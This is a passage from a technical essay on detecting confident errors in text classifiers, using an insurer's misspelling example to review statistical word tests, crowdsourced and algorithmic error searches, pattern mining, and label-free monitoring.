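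A development team may even have two classifiers with different weaknesses and be unable to tell them apart. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial words to product reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other, and in the final test data it appeared in 10% of both. They then trained classifiers until they had pairs whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1% but whose final test accuracy differed by at least 5%. Because they searched for these pairs, the experiment does not show how common such pairs are.

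A result from Apostolova and Kreek seems to contradict all this. They took three collections of documents, kept 30% of each as a clean test set and damaged the rest. At a noise level of 50%, they cut half of the training documents to half their length, mixed foreign text into half of them and changed many of the labels. Cross-validation on the damaged documents underestimated accuracy on the clean ones, which was on average 25% higher at a noise level of 50% and 11% higher at 25%.

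The two findings are compatible because this damage was random. Random label errors lower the measured accuracy, because a wrong label in the test data counts against a classifier that gave the right answer. But they don't link any particular word to a class, so the classifier had no false pattern to learn that would also have raised its test score. One of the three classifiers also ignored every word that occurred five times or fewer, which would have removed "acount". The experiment is somewhat reassuring for an insurer with badly scanned letters, but only if the scanning errors are unrelated to the letters' classes.

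### One letter in 10,000

Letters from after the change do contain the errors, but only 100 in a million contain "acount", so the 90 mistakes add just 0.009 percentage points to the error rate.

A change of that size disappears in the ordinary variation between samples. Suppose that the classifier is right on 98% of letters and that the insurer checks 10,000 of them. The standard error of the measured accuracy, which is the typical size of its random deviation, is:

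standard error = √(0.98 × 0.02 ÷ 10,000) = 0.14 percentage points

This is about 15 times the effect of the "acount" letters. Clerks would have to read nearly ten million letters to bring the standard error down to half of that 0.009-point effect, which would make the effect just detectable.

The insurer could instead hope to come across the letters themselves. In a random sample of *n* letters:

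chance of at least one "acount" letter = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

One misfiled complaint looks like any other mistake, so a reviewer would probably need to see about three with the same misspelling before suspecting a pattern.

| Letters checked | Chance of at least one "acount" letter | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 8% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 58% |
| 63,000 | 99.8% | 95% |

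At one minute per letter, checking 63,000 letters takes 1,050 hours. If the insurer checks 2,000 letters every month, it will find its third "acount" letter after 15 months on average, by which time the classifier will have misfiled about 1,350 complaints. Leaving out the letters that clerks read anyway helps a little. If 600,000 letters are above the confidence threshold, as in the earlier calibration example, the 90 errors make up 1.5 in every 10,000. To do much better, the insurer would have to focus its sample on particular kinds of letter.

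Some companies use active learning to choose which documents to check, but this method is poorly suited to finding high-confidence errors. A program selects the documents that people should label next, commonly those on which the classifier is least certain, because labelling a doubtful letter usually improves the classifier more than labelling an obvious one. A complaint containing "acount", classified with 97.6% confidence, therefore ranks behind all 400,000 letters below the threshold.

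The program may still select an "acount" letter by luck. At most ten or so of the month's "acount" letters have a confidence below the threshold. If they are spread evenly among the 400,000 and the program selects 1,000 letters for labelling, the chance that it includes at least one of the ten is about one in 40. With the lightly smoothed naive Bayes classifier from the earlier example, adding one such letter to the training data would remove most of the word's influence.

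### A statistical test for every word

Searching the training data costs much less than reading new letters, because the labels already exist. A developer can count how often each word occurs in each class and look for words that are suspiciously one-sided. Wiegand and colleagues found "commentator" and "football" by ranking words by pointwise mutual information, which for a given class is:

score = ln(share of the word's occurrences that are in the class ÷ the class's share of all documents)

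This works for common words. But a word that occurs once gets the highest possible score, so people who use the ranking normally set a minimum count. In the insurer's data, "acount" would tie for first place with the roughly 2,500 tokens that happen to occur in four routine letters and no complaints.

Gardner and colleagues proposed a test that takes both the share and the number of occurrences into account. For a word that occurs *n* times:

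z = (p̂ − p₀) ÷ √(p₀ × (1 − p₀) ÷ n)

Here p̂ is the share of the word's occurrences that belong to the class, and p₀ is the share expected if the word were unrelated to the class, which is 0.5 for two equal classes. A large *z* means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. For "acount", p̂ is 1 and *n* is 4, so *z* = 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2.

The *z* required depends on the number of words tested. Gardner and colleagues tested the 28,000 words in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. At the usual 0.01 level, chance could produce up to 280 false alarms, so they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. Each word then has to be so one-sided that chance would produce the result less than once in 2.8 million cases, which requires a *z* of about 4.96.

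SNLI has three classes, but the calculation is easier with the insurer's two. If a word occurs in one class only, p̂ is 1 and the formula reduces to *z* = √n. The word therefore needs 25 occurrences to be flagged. The formula relies on an approximation that is poor for small numbers. An exact calculation asks when (1/2)^n falls below 1 in 2.8 million, which gives 22 occurrences. For words that occur in both classes, the required share depends strongly on *n*:

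| Occurrences of the word | Share in one class needed for a flag |
|---|---|
| 4 | impossible |
| 25 | 99.6%, so all 25 |
| 100 | 74.8% |
| 1,000 | 57.8% |
| 10,000 | 52.5% |

So the test readily detects slight imbalances in common words but cannot detect even a complete imbalance in a rare one. Dropping the correction would not help the insurer, because an exact test of "acount" alone at the 0.01 level would still need seven occurrences, and there are only four. Vocabulary size matters little, since increasing it from 28,000 to 100,000 words raises the number of occurrences the corrected exact test needs only from 22 to 24.

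Unequal class sizes matter more. If only 10% of the training letters were complaints, the exact test with 28,000 words would require seven occurrences of a word found only in complaints, but 141 of a word found only in routine letters. A misspelling that causes complaints to be classified as routine would therefore be even harder to detect.

Classifiers can learn from far fewer examples than the test requires, and four were enough in the naive Bayes example. Words that occur roughly 4 to 21 times can therefore strongly affect predictions without the test flagging them.

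Later users of the test have sometimes raised the limit further. Fang, Do and colleagues (2023), in *CKBP v2*, applied it to 3,852 words in a set of everyday statements that experts had judged plausible or implausible. They ignored every word with fewer than 20 occurrences, on the grounds that such words were not statistically significant. But because only about 22% of the statements were plausible, a word that occurred only in plausible ones would pass the exact test with as few as nine occurrences.

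Gardner and colleagues also checked whether language models use the words that the test finds. They gave two models single words on their own and compared the 50 highest-scoring words for each class with the 50 lowest-scoring ones. The model trained on SNLI gave the associated class a probability 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the high-scoring words. For the other model, trained on a much smaller collection, the difference was 2.2 points. Single words are strange inputs, as the team acknowledges, and a model may treat the same words differently in a sentence. The experiment left out words that occurred fewer than 20 times, and the highest-scoring words included "for", "to" and "there", so the results concern very common words with a slight imbalance.

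### Which words should count as evidence

The test measures departures from a strict ideal. Gardner and colleagues assume that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry any information about the class. They call such tasks competency problems. Even "amazing" should not count as evidence that a film review is positive, because it may follow "not" or be sarcastic. They accept that a system built only to sort reviews accurately would do well to use the word, but their concern is with datasets meant to measure whether a machine understands language.

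Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that real language almost never meets this condition. He built a miniature language for restaurant reviews, in which every sentence has a subject, a linking verb and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious". For none of the three parts to be informative about a review's class, reviewers must praise pizza exactly as often as sushi, and negated verbs such as "wasn't" must make up exactly half of the verbs in positive sentences and half in negative ones. A larger grammar would add more such conditions. Associations between words and classes are therefore normal, and deciding which ones are a threat takes knowledge of the subject.

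Eisenstein suggests asking what would happen if a word were changed and the rest of the text stayed the same. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" does not usually affect whether a sentence is positive, but replacing "delicious" with "greasy" does. "Pizza" may still appear more often in positive reviews because the reviewers happen to like pizza, and a classifier that learns this association will fail on reviewers who don't.

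This objection is even stronger for sorting documents by topic or purpose, where many words are legitimate evidence. A news story that mentions barley is more likely than others to be about barley, and in the insurer's letters, "complaint" and "ombudsman" should count heavily. The change-one-word question distinguishes these words from the misspelling fairly well. Correcting "acount" to "account" never turns a routine letter into a complaint, but replacing "complaint" with "query" in "please treat this letter as a complaint" may well change the class.

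Someone who knows the business has to answer that question for each word. The corrected test would miss "acount" and give the insurer a long list of common words, many of which are good evidence.

Making every word equally common in both classes would not necessarily prevent these errors either. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) shows this with a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" are labelled negative. Each of the four words occurs once in each class, so no word on its own indicates the class. A classifier can still memorise that "very good" is positive and then misclassify "not very good". Balancing every combination of words as well would leave the classifier nothing to learn from. If the insurer added four complaints containing "acount" from other branches to its training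 data, the word would be balanced, but "acount" together with the first branch's address would still occur only in routine letters.

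## Finding the errors with human checking

Random checks would take too long to find the "acount" errors, so clerks need a better way of choosing which letters to read. Some researchers have left the choice to people who try to make the classifier fail, and others have used an algorithm. Clerks can also use a list of suspicious words to choose letters.

### Paying people to find failures

Attenberg and colleagues built their system, Beat the Machine, to test classifiers that screen web pages for advertisers. Hate speech makes up less than 0.1% of web pages. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of the pages in each class, a random sample of 20,000 pages contains about 20 pages of hate speech, and the classifier misses one of them. The same sample contains about 1,000 harmless pages that it wrongly flags. (The paper prints "95% error rate" here, but its arithmetic needs 5%.)

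The team asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to submit the addresses of web pages that the classifier would get wrong. Workers earned one cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each misclassified page. Other people, whom the team trusted, supplied the true labels.

In the first version, workers waited between a few minutes and a few hours for a verdict, so they could not tell whether they were playing well. The team then started showing them the classifier's answer immediately. After that, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier mislabelled as hate speech, since these were easier to find, and some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The team solved much of this by splitting the task by type of error, which let the system reject pages of the wrong type immediately.

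In the final version, the bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. Workers earned the full 50 cents if the classifier was close to 100% confident and proportionally less if it was 75% confident. They also got a small bonus for a page that the classifier labelled correctly but with low confidence.

For comparison, student interns checked a stratified sample. The team divided the range of scores into equal bands and drew the same number of pages from each. This method is standard because it includes more doubtful pages, and therefore more errors, than a plain random sample.

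| Classifier | Errors among the workers' submissions | Errors in the stratified sample |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |
| Adult content | more than 25% | 16% |

These percentages reflect different amounts of work. The workers saw the classifier's answer before they submitted a page, so they could drop the pages it got right, and the 27% leaves out those attempts. The difference in the kind of error is more convincing. In a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier had rated an offensive page as harmless with 100% confidence, while most errors in the stratified sample had scores near the boundary between the classes.

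Attenberg and colleagues also checked whether the errors the workers found were just unrelated oddities. They trained a new model on these errors alone to separate wrongly flagged pages from wrongly passed ones. It did well on the workers' errors held out of training, which would be unlikely if the errors had nothing in common. But it did poorly on the errors from the stratified sample, and a model trained on those did poorly on the workers' errors. The two methods seem to find different kinds of errors, so an insurer might want to use both.

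An insurer could ask its staff to write complaints that the classifier labels "routine". People look for failures they can imagine, so someone at head office would probably try sarcasm or extreme politeness, and hardly anyone would suspect a misspelling like "acount". Head office staff would find that error only by making the same typo, but someone at the branch could find it on the first attempt by using the branch's own template. The insurer would therefore benefit from recruiting staff from every office that sends or receives letters, and from letting them start from real letters instead of a blank page.

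### Letting an algorithm choose

Lakkaraju and colleagues use an algorithm to select which confidently classified items a person should read. It first divides the items into groups. A pattern-mining program lists combinations of features that often occur together, such as "contains 'policy' and does not contain 'refund'". The algorithm then selects these patterns one at a time until every item belongs to a group. It gives priority to short patterns that cover many ungrouped items and whose items resemble one another in both content and confidence but differ from the items in other groups. The classifier probably treats similar items similarly, so if one item in a group is misclassified, the others are more likely to be misclassified too.

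The second step treats the groups as a multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, who has to decide between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that he has hardly tried. A person first reads one item from each group. After that, the rule is:

next group = the group with the highest (average reward so far + allowance for uncertainty)

The allowance is large for groups from which the person has read little. An error earns a reward of 1, and each reading costs up to 0.2, depending for text on its length. Each reading also removes an item from its group, so early results gradually become a poorer guide to what is left. The algorithm corrects for this by giving each earlier result a weight:

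weight = items left in the group now ÷ items left when the result came in

If a group had 80 items left when a result came in and has 40 left now, that result counts half.

The team tested the method on four datasets with a confidence threshold of 0.65:

| Data | Class searched for errors | How the classifier's weakness arose |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 sentences from film reviews | positive | the team removed some groups of negative sentences from the training data |
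| 10,000 subjective or objective sentences about films | objective | the team removed groups of sentences in the same way |
| 50,000 Amazon reviews | positive | the classifier learned from reviews of electronics and then sorted reviews of books |
| 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs | cat | the team kept only black dogs and cats that were not black |

In each test, the algorithm could request true labels for 20% of the items in its search. The errors clustered in some groups more than in others. The entropy of their distribution across groups, which is low when a few groups contain most of the errors, was about 32 to 37% lower than when the team assigned items at random to groups of the same sizes.

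The main measure was cumulative regret, the difference between the reward collected and the reward from always drawing on the best group. On the photographs, the full method had less regret than choosing items at random, by lowest confidence or by least similarity to the training data. Given the same groups, the team's bandit rule had the lowest regret on three of the datasets, and a standard rule did slightly better on the Amazon reviews. When searching the photographs, the algorithm often returned to groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were missing from the training data, and seldom to the white cats, which were included. Regret is useful for ranking search methods, but it doesn't directly measure how many errors an insurer will find per hundred letters.

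Conditions in these tests were also much easier than in the insurer's post. Errors are far more common just above the tests' threshold of 65% than above 95%. In three of the four datasets, the team created the weakness by deleting whole groups of training examples, which tends to produce large groups of errors. A search budget of 20% would also take clerks a lot of time. If half of the 600,000 letters the insurer files automatically each month are routine, clerks would have to read 60,000 of them, which would take 1,000 hours at a minute per letter.

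Grouping would probably fail before cost became a problem. Frequent-pattern programs leave out rare combinations, and only about 90 of those 300,000 routine letters contain "acount". The algorithm would place them in larger groups defined by common words, among thousands of correctly filed letters. If a developer made a separate group for "acount" by hand, the first letter read from it would be an error. The algorithm would then keep returning to that group, because each remaining letter earns the same reward.

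### Ninety copies of one error

*A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018) mainly criticises rewarding a search for finding similar errors repeatedly. When Bansal and Weld ran the best possible bandit search on photographs of cats and dogs, most of the first five errors it found were similar-looking striped cats near a cage. Counting errors gives as much credit for the fifth such cat as for the first example of a new problem. It also gives no credit for showing how far a problem extends, and it treats a rare error the same as one in a region with many documents.

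They propose measuring how much of the search area the discovered errors help to explain:

coverage = the sum over all items of (confidence in the item) × (similarity to the nearest discovered error)

Suppose the 90 "acount" letters are practically identical, with a similarity of 1, and have nothing in common with any other letter. With a mean confidence of 97%, the first error found adds about 87 to the coverage, and the other 89 add nothing. An error from a different group of 40 identical letters would add about 39, so after the first "acount" error, finding one in that group would increase coverage more than finding another "acount" error.

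Bansal and Weld's search multiplies the coverage that an item would add by the estimated chance that the classifier got it wrong. The estimate starts from the classifier's confidence and changes with the share of errors found among similar items. They rebuilt the four datasets because the earlier code and data were not available. Their search achieved between 24% and 46% more coverage than the bandit search, and on average 60.9% of the coverage from a greedy search that was given the location of every error. Some of the advantage over the bandit search comes from measuring coverage, which the bandit search was not designed to maximize.

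A later test casts doubt on the measure. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, used the same four datasets and drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 items from each. With 100 readings per sample, reading the least confident predictions gave more coverage than Bansal and Weld's search on all four datasets. Bansal and Weld had found the opposite, and the two papers do not establish why. Maurer and Bennette point out that the formula uses the confidence of the items near an error, not the confidence of the error itself, so many low-confidence errors can produce a high score.

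Another disadvantage for the insurer is that the measure favours large groups. All the "acount" letters together make up only about 0.03% of the possible coverage in the routine pile, so a search that aims for coverage is unlikely to prioritise them.

### More errors than the confidence predicts

Maurer and Bennette have a more basic objection to counting high-confidence errors. A perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong on about 35% of its predictions at a confidence of 65%, so finding errors there may only confirm that the scores are accurate. They are interested in whether the classifier makes more errors than its scores imply:

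standardized discovery ratio = errors found ÷ the sum of (1 − confidence) over all items read

If clerks check 100 letters that were each classified with 70% confidence, they should expect 30 errors. If they find 30, the ratio of actual to expected errors is 30 ÷ 30 = 1, and the errors need no further explanation. If they check five letters containing "acount" that were each classified with 97.6% confidence, and all five classifications are wrong, the ratio is 5 ÷ 0.12, or about 42.

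The ratio can mislead when it is based on only a few letters. A single wrong letter with a confidence of 97.6% also gives a ratio of 42, although one letter in 42 at that confidence should be wrong even if the scores are accurate. Chance is not a plausible explanation for five wrong letters out of five. If the scores were accurate and the errors independent, the probability would be 0.024^5, less than one in 100 million.

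The paper also introduces a search method based on the problem of where to build depots so that no customer is too far from one. The reward for finding an error with confidence *c* is ln(1 ÷ (1 − *c*)), which is 1.05 at 65% and 3.7 at 97.6%. The method adds up these rewards and subtracts the average distance from an item to its nearest discovered error, so that the errors do not all come from one place. After a person reads each chosen item, a small logistic regression uses the items' features and the classifier's confidence to re-estimate which items are likely to be misclassified.

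On the two sets of film sentences, the new search, the coverage search, the bandit and reading the least confident predictions all had similar ratios. The classifiers there were most overconfident at fairly low confidence, where errors are easy to find. On the Amazon reviews and photographs, the classifiers were more overconfident at high confidence, and the new search typically did best. Its median ratio on the photographs was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit and of reading the least confident predictions.

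These results are the more relevant ones because the insurer's errors are also at high confidence, but an improvement of 1.2 or 1.6 times is small compared with the rarity of "acount". The ratio may be more useful to the insurer than the search. It could be close to 1 for all 600,000 automatically filed letters, but for any group that someone has reason to suspect, reading a handful of letters can show whether the scores are badly wrong.

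### Asking people to contradict the classifier

Knowing something about what the classifier relies on can help people find its errors. In *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019), a program first learns short rules that imitate the classifier's confident predictions. One rule might be that a review is positive if it contains "best" but not "bad". The program then shows a worker a real review that fits the rule and that the classifier has confidently labelled positive.

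If the review is in fact negative, the worker has found an error. If it is positive, the worker tries to rewrite it as a negative review that still fits the rule, for instance by adding that the best part was the closing credits. A worker who cannot think of a suitable change can reject the example. The system chooses the next rule with a bandit algorithm.

Vandenhof and Law tested this on film reviews, food reviews and text messages, and created the errors by removing a cluster of training data. After subtracting a fixed penalty for each action, the value of the errors found was 68%, 32% and 69% higher, respectively, than with the bandit search of Lakkaraju and colleagues. Choosing the rules at random worked about as well as choosing them with the bandit, so most of the benefit seems to come from the rules and the workers. The rules did not help on the film reviews, where their precision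 was only 60.7%.

The rule program would almost certainly not produce a rule about "acount", because its short list of rules has to cover as many predictions as possible. But a developer can easily write by hand the rule that a letter containing "acount" is routine, and a clerk could disprove it with a single complaint from the branch that contains the word. The developer would still have to work out which of the many rare words are worth writing a rule for.

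### Five letters for each suspicious word

Suppose that the insurer has a list of 200 tokens that were rare in training and now occur more often. Comparing word counts in old and new letters can produce such a list without any labels. "acount" would be a candidate, since its frequency rose from 40 to 100 per million letters. For each token, clerks read five letters that the classifier filed as routine without review:

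200 tokens × 5 letters = 1,000 labels

At a minute per letter, the check takes about 17 hours. It would show that all five "acount" letters are complaints. A random sample of 1,000 automatically filed letters would contain an average of 0.15 letters with "acount", so in most months the insurer would find none.

False alarms are not a serious problem with this method. If 1% of the other automatically filed letters are wrong, a harmless token has a chance of about one in 100,000 of showing three or more errors in five letters. The chance that any harmless token on the list does so is about one in 500. On roughly one list in five, a harmless token would show two errors in five letters by chance, so after two errors the clerks should read a few more letters containing that token before drawing a conclusion.

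The insurer could save most of the labels by borrowing the basic idea of the bandit search. Clerks would read one letter for each token, and four more only if the first was misclassified. About two of the 200 first letters will be misclassified by chance and one because of "acount", so clerks would need around 212 labels instead of 1,000. However, a token that causes errors in only half of its letters would be missed half the time, compared with about 3% of the time if clerks read five letters for every token.

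The 1,000 labels can reveal the "acount" error only if "acount" is on the list. A list of 5,000 tokens would require 25,000 labels. A long list is quite possible, because 40,000 tokens in the example occurred in exactly four training letters and many of them will appear to have become more common by chance.

### Testing each word in a log of checked letters

Each time someone checks a letter, the insurer can record whether the classifier was right, then search these records for words that occur mostly in misclassified letters. Suppose the records cover 5,000 letters and the classifier was wrong on 5% of them. Six letters contain "acount", and the classifier was wrong on all six. If the word had nothing to do with the errors, the probability of this would be 0.05^6, or one in 64 million.

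The log may contain 50,000 different tokens, so this probability also needs the Bonferroni correction, here a multiplication by the number of tokens:

six letters, all wrong: 50,000 × 0.05^6 = about 0.0008

four letters, all wrong: 50,000 × 0.05^4 = about 0.3

Four letters could therefore easily be a coincidence. Five give a result of 0.016, which would normally count as significant, and six are strong evidence. The similar test on the training data, where a word had to occur only in one class, required 22 letters because half of the letters belong to each class, whereas only one letter in 20 is an error here.

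A random sample of 5,000 letters would contain an average of 0.5 "acount" letters. To reach six, the log would have to include letters from other sources, such as tips from staff or complaints discovered when the customer wrote again.

The doubtful letters that clerks read every day are a poor substitute. Few of them contain "acount", and the classifier's error rate on doubtful letters is much higher. If that rate were 25%, the test would require ten letters, all misclassified, to bring the corrected probability below 0.05.

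The branch's address would also pass the test, because it is in the same template as "acount". A developer can tell which one caused the errors by correcting the spelling in the six letters and running the classifier again. If the predictions change to "complaint", the misspelling was responsible.

### Describing errors in as few bits as possible

When several words and combinations of words pass such a test, the result can be a long list that repeats itself. A method called PREMISE tries to produce a short one. Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*, base it on the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete description of it. The total includes the length of the explanation itself:

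total length = bits to describe the patterns + bits to describe the data with their help

The word "acount" occurs in six of the 5,000 letters. There are about 2.2 × 10^19 ways to choose six letters out of 5,000, so telling someone which six contain the word takes log₂ of that number, or 64.2 bits. If the recipient already knows which 250 letters were misclassified, and the word occurs only in those, the sender has to identify six letters out of 250, which takes 38.2 bits, or 26 fewer.

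This is nearly the same calculation as in the test, on a different scale, since a chance of one in 2^26 is one in about 67 million. Naming one word out of 50,000 takes log₂(50,000) = 15.6 bits, which has the same effect as the Bonferroni correction. By the paper's formula, adding a pattern takes about 20 more bits in this example, so PREMISE would leave "acount" out on the evidence of six letters but include it on the evidence of about nine.

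The program starts with single words and keeps adding, extending or merging patterns as long as this shortens the total description length. Each pattern must also be significant at the 0.01 level in Fisher's exact test, a standard test of whether two things occur together more often than by chance. Hedderich and colleagues do not correct this test for the number of patterns, because they use it only as a preliminary filter and make the final selection by description length.

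A pattern can combine words that occur together, such as "how" and "many", with alternatives, such as "color" or "colour". PREMISE looks for alternatives among a word's five nearest neighbours in pretrained embeddings. These embeddings use pieces of words, so misspellings may well be close to one another. In that case, PREMISE could combine "complant", "complaimt" and "compaint" into one pattern even if each occurs only three times in the log, too rarely for PREMISE to notice it alone.

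The team analysed Visual7W, a model that answers multiple-choice questions about pictures and was right 54% of the time. From 28,032 questions, PREMISE extracted 29 patterns for wrong answers, while a decision tree produced more than 4,000 patterns in total. One of the 29 was the "unknown" symbol, which replaces any word outside the model's vocabulary. The model was more likely to get a question wrong when the question contained such a word. The pattern does not identify any particular word, and it covers errors at every level of confidence.

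The same analysis found that the model tended to answer questions about the time on a clock correctly. This was because the vocabulary contained few times of day, so the correct answer in the data was usually the "unknown" symbol. The model got credit for a useless answer, so words missing from a vocabulary can also hide errors and make a model look better than it is.

Hedderich and colleagues tested whether PREMISE's patterns could help repair a model that finds names of people, places and organisations in text. The model had an F1 score of 0.93 on the kind of text it was trained on and 0.61 on a more varied collection. PREMISE produced 190 patterns. Some came from a different way of writing brackets and others from Bible passages in which nobody had labelled the names. The team picked the 50 strongest patterns and selected up to five new sentences for each, 240 in all. Further training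 on these sentences raised the score on the varied collection to 0.67, compared with 0.62 for sentences chosen at random.

That is a large gain from so few sentences, but part of it may come from learning the new collection's labelling rules, which differed in places, rather than from correcting real mistakes. The bracket pattern is closer to the insurer's problem because both come from a small difference in how someone prepared the text.

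A shorter paper, *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2023), introduces a software library that lets developers run PREMISE with a few lines of code. The insurer would still need a log with enough letters containing the misspelling "acount".

### Hypotheses written by language models

A language model can also read a few errors and suggest what they have in common. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024) compared GPT-3.5, a now outdated OpenAI model, with 168 survey participants.

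The team started with texts that a classifier had mislabelled with at least 65% confidence. To get more, they used programs that replace words, or change letters within words, until the classifier fails. They gave GPT-3.5 or a survey participant the original and the altered text and asked for a possible reason for the error, then for a different weakness that the classifier might have. GPT-3.5 and the participants then wrote new examples to match these hypotheses, and the team added the examples to the training data and retrained the classifier.

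The tests covered two classifiers and three tasks: judging film reviews, deciding whether two sentences mean the same and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. According to Lippmann and colleagues, the number of high-confidence errors fell by 22.37% with examples from GPT-3.5 and by 15.78% with examples from people. These averages seem to pool the errors from all the tests, which gives most weight to the third task. Several participants had not understood that task, and one classifier made more errors after training on their examples. If each test counts equally, the figures in the paper give a much smaller difference:

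| Extra training examples | Mean reduction, all 12 tests | Mean reduction, six tests with changed letters |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 23% | 20% |
| Written by people | 22% | 18% |
| Known errors with correct labels | 8% | 9% |

Using the hypotheses therefore helped more than just feeding the known errors back into training, including on text with changed letters, the closest of these tests to misspellings. Accuracy on unaltered text changed by no more than about one percentage point. GPT-3.5 also cost much less than the participants ($46 compared with $1,072), but people occasionally noticed something it missed. One participant recognised that changing "June 15" to "John 15" had turned a date into a Bible reference.

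The team counted the errors on text that a program had altered to fool the classifier, so the reductions may not carry over to ordinary letters. GPT-3.5 was also given the original next to the altered version, which made the difference hard to miss. The insurer would not have such originals, and a model given only six misfiled letters might miss the dropped "c", as people do, and attribute the errors to the template's polite tone instead. The insurer could create similar pairs by running the misfiled letters through a spelling checker, then give the model both versions.

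A language model's explanation is a guess, even when it is plausible. If the explanation involves a specific word, clerks can test it by searching the routine pile for that word and reading five of the letters that contain it.

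## Watching a live classifier without true labels

Clerks can check a suspicious word by reading five letters that contain it, but the insurer must first choose which words to check. New letters arrive without true labels, so the insurer has to choose using each letter's text, predicted class and confidence.

### Word counts

The simplest signal is the share of words that never occurred in the training letters. It rises when a new scanner garbles text or a new illness appears, and the rise is clearer if the insurer calculates the share for each branch. But "acount" doesn't raise it, because that misspelling occurred four times in the training letters and so counts as known. Even a new misspelling barely raises it. If letters average 300 words and 1.5% of the words are unseen, a month's post contains 4.5 million unseen words. A hundred letters with "complant" would raise that number by 0.002%.

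The insurer therefore has to count each rare token separately. The frequency of "acount" rose 2.5-fold, from 4 in 100,000 training letters to 100 in a million. An alarm set at a tenfold increase would not go off until the monthly count reached 400.

Setting the alarm at 2.5-fold could instead cause many false alarms, because four letters are too few to estimate a rate reliably. The training set and the month's post together contain 104 "acount" letters, and one-eleventh of all the letters are in the training set. If the use of the word had not changed, there would still be a 3.5% chance of four or fewer of the 104 falling in the training set. Across 40,000 rare tokens, that could mean about 1,400 false alarms, which would take clerks about 117 hours to clear at five letters each.

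Comparing each month with the one before works better, since both counts come from a million letters. If the letters were independent, a rise from 40 to 100 would occur by chance less than once in a million times. But real letters are not independent. The name of a storm can appear in thousands of them within a week, and the classifier may sort nearly all of them correctly. A monthly comparison can also miss a slow change, so the insurer needs an older baseline too.

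A count also doesn't show which class the letters belong to. If the branch had switched its 40 monthly letters from routine business to complaints without sending any more, the classifier would have made the same kind of error and the count would not have changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this weakness in monitoring generally. Practitioners use changes in the input data to estimate lost accuracy, although the two are only weakly correlated. For example, a fault that empties a whole group of data columns might barely affect accuracy, while slightly outdated values in another column can reduce it a lot.

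### Prediction counts

The insurer can also track the share of letters that the classifier labels "routine". Ninety misfiled letters change this share by only 0.009 percentage points, which is too little to notice because random variation typically moves it by about 0.05 points. The share does change noticeably when a price rise brings in more complaints. Groh lists this as prior probability shift, a change in the mix of classes that leaves everything else the same. The classifier may still label the extra complaints correctly, in which case staff who respond to the alarm will be looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

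Counting predictions for each token is more informative, but the counts don't show whether the predictions are right. At least 90% of letters containing "acount" go to "routine", and so do most letters containing "enclosed". The two counts look the same, even though only "enclosed" is good evidence for "routine", since people mostly write it in routine letters.

Watching for a change in a token's predictions does not help much either. Last month, the "acount" letters were routine, and the classifier labelled nearly all of them correctly. This month, none are routine, but the classifier still labels at least 90% of them that way, so its errors keep the predicted share almost constant. Suppose that none of last month's 40 letters was labelled a complaint or fell below the confidence threshold, and that ten of this month's 100 did. Chance would produce a split like that about 3% of the time,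 which would cause too many false alarms across thousands of tokens.

### Deleting the word and correcting it

A more direct method is to edit the document, run the classifier again and record whether the predicted class changes. The deletion test removes the rare or misspelt token, and the respelling test replaces a misspelt token with its correct spelling.

Two complaints given to the lightly smoothed naive Bayes classifier show how the tests differ. The first contains "acount", and its other words favour "complaint" by 10 to 1. We assume that "account" is equally common in both classes. The second contains "ombudsman", which occurred in four training complaints and no routine letters, and its other words favour "routine" by 10 to 1.

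| Version of the letter | Complaint with "acount" | Complaint with "ombudsman" |
|---|---|---|
| As written | routine, 97.6% | complaint, 97.6% |
| Word deleted | complaint, 90.9% | routine, 90.9% |
| Word respelt | complaint, 90.9% | nothing to correct |

Deletion reverses both predictions by the same amount, although the classifier was wrong about one letter and right about the other. The test measures how much a word affects the prediction, and a large effect can be justified. It would also produce a very long list, because the roughly 5,000 tokens that fall into one class by chance have as much influence as "acount".

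The respelling test can reveal errors without a clerk labelling any letters, because correcting a spelling mistake does not change whether a letter is a complaint. The original and corrected letters therefore have the same true label. If the classifier gives them different classes, at least one prediction must be wrong, and with only two classes exactly one is. The wrong prediction is probably the one for the misspelt letter, since the classifier learned "account" from thousands of examples and "acount" from four.

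"Ombudsman" has no exact substitute, so deleting it or replacing it with "manager" may change what the letter means. If the prediction then changes, the true label may have changed too, and only someone who reads the letter can decide.

The respelling test can miss an error, because the classifier may give both versions the same wrong class. For example, the branch's template might also contain "referance", with the same factor of 401. Correcting "acount" alone would then leave the odds at 40 to 1 for "routine", so the prediction would not change. The program should correct all the misspellings in a letter together, and correct them one at a time only if the prediction changes.

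False alarms come mainly from bad corrections. "Complant" could be a misspelling of "complaint" or "compliant". Two medicines can have names that differ by one or two characters, and swapping them may change what the customer is asking for. A trivial change can also alter the predicted class of a letter near the boundary between classes, but the insurer can exclude such letters by testing only those above the confidence threshold.

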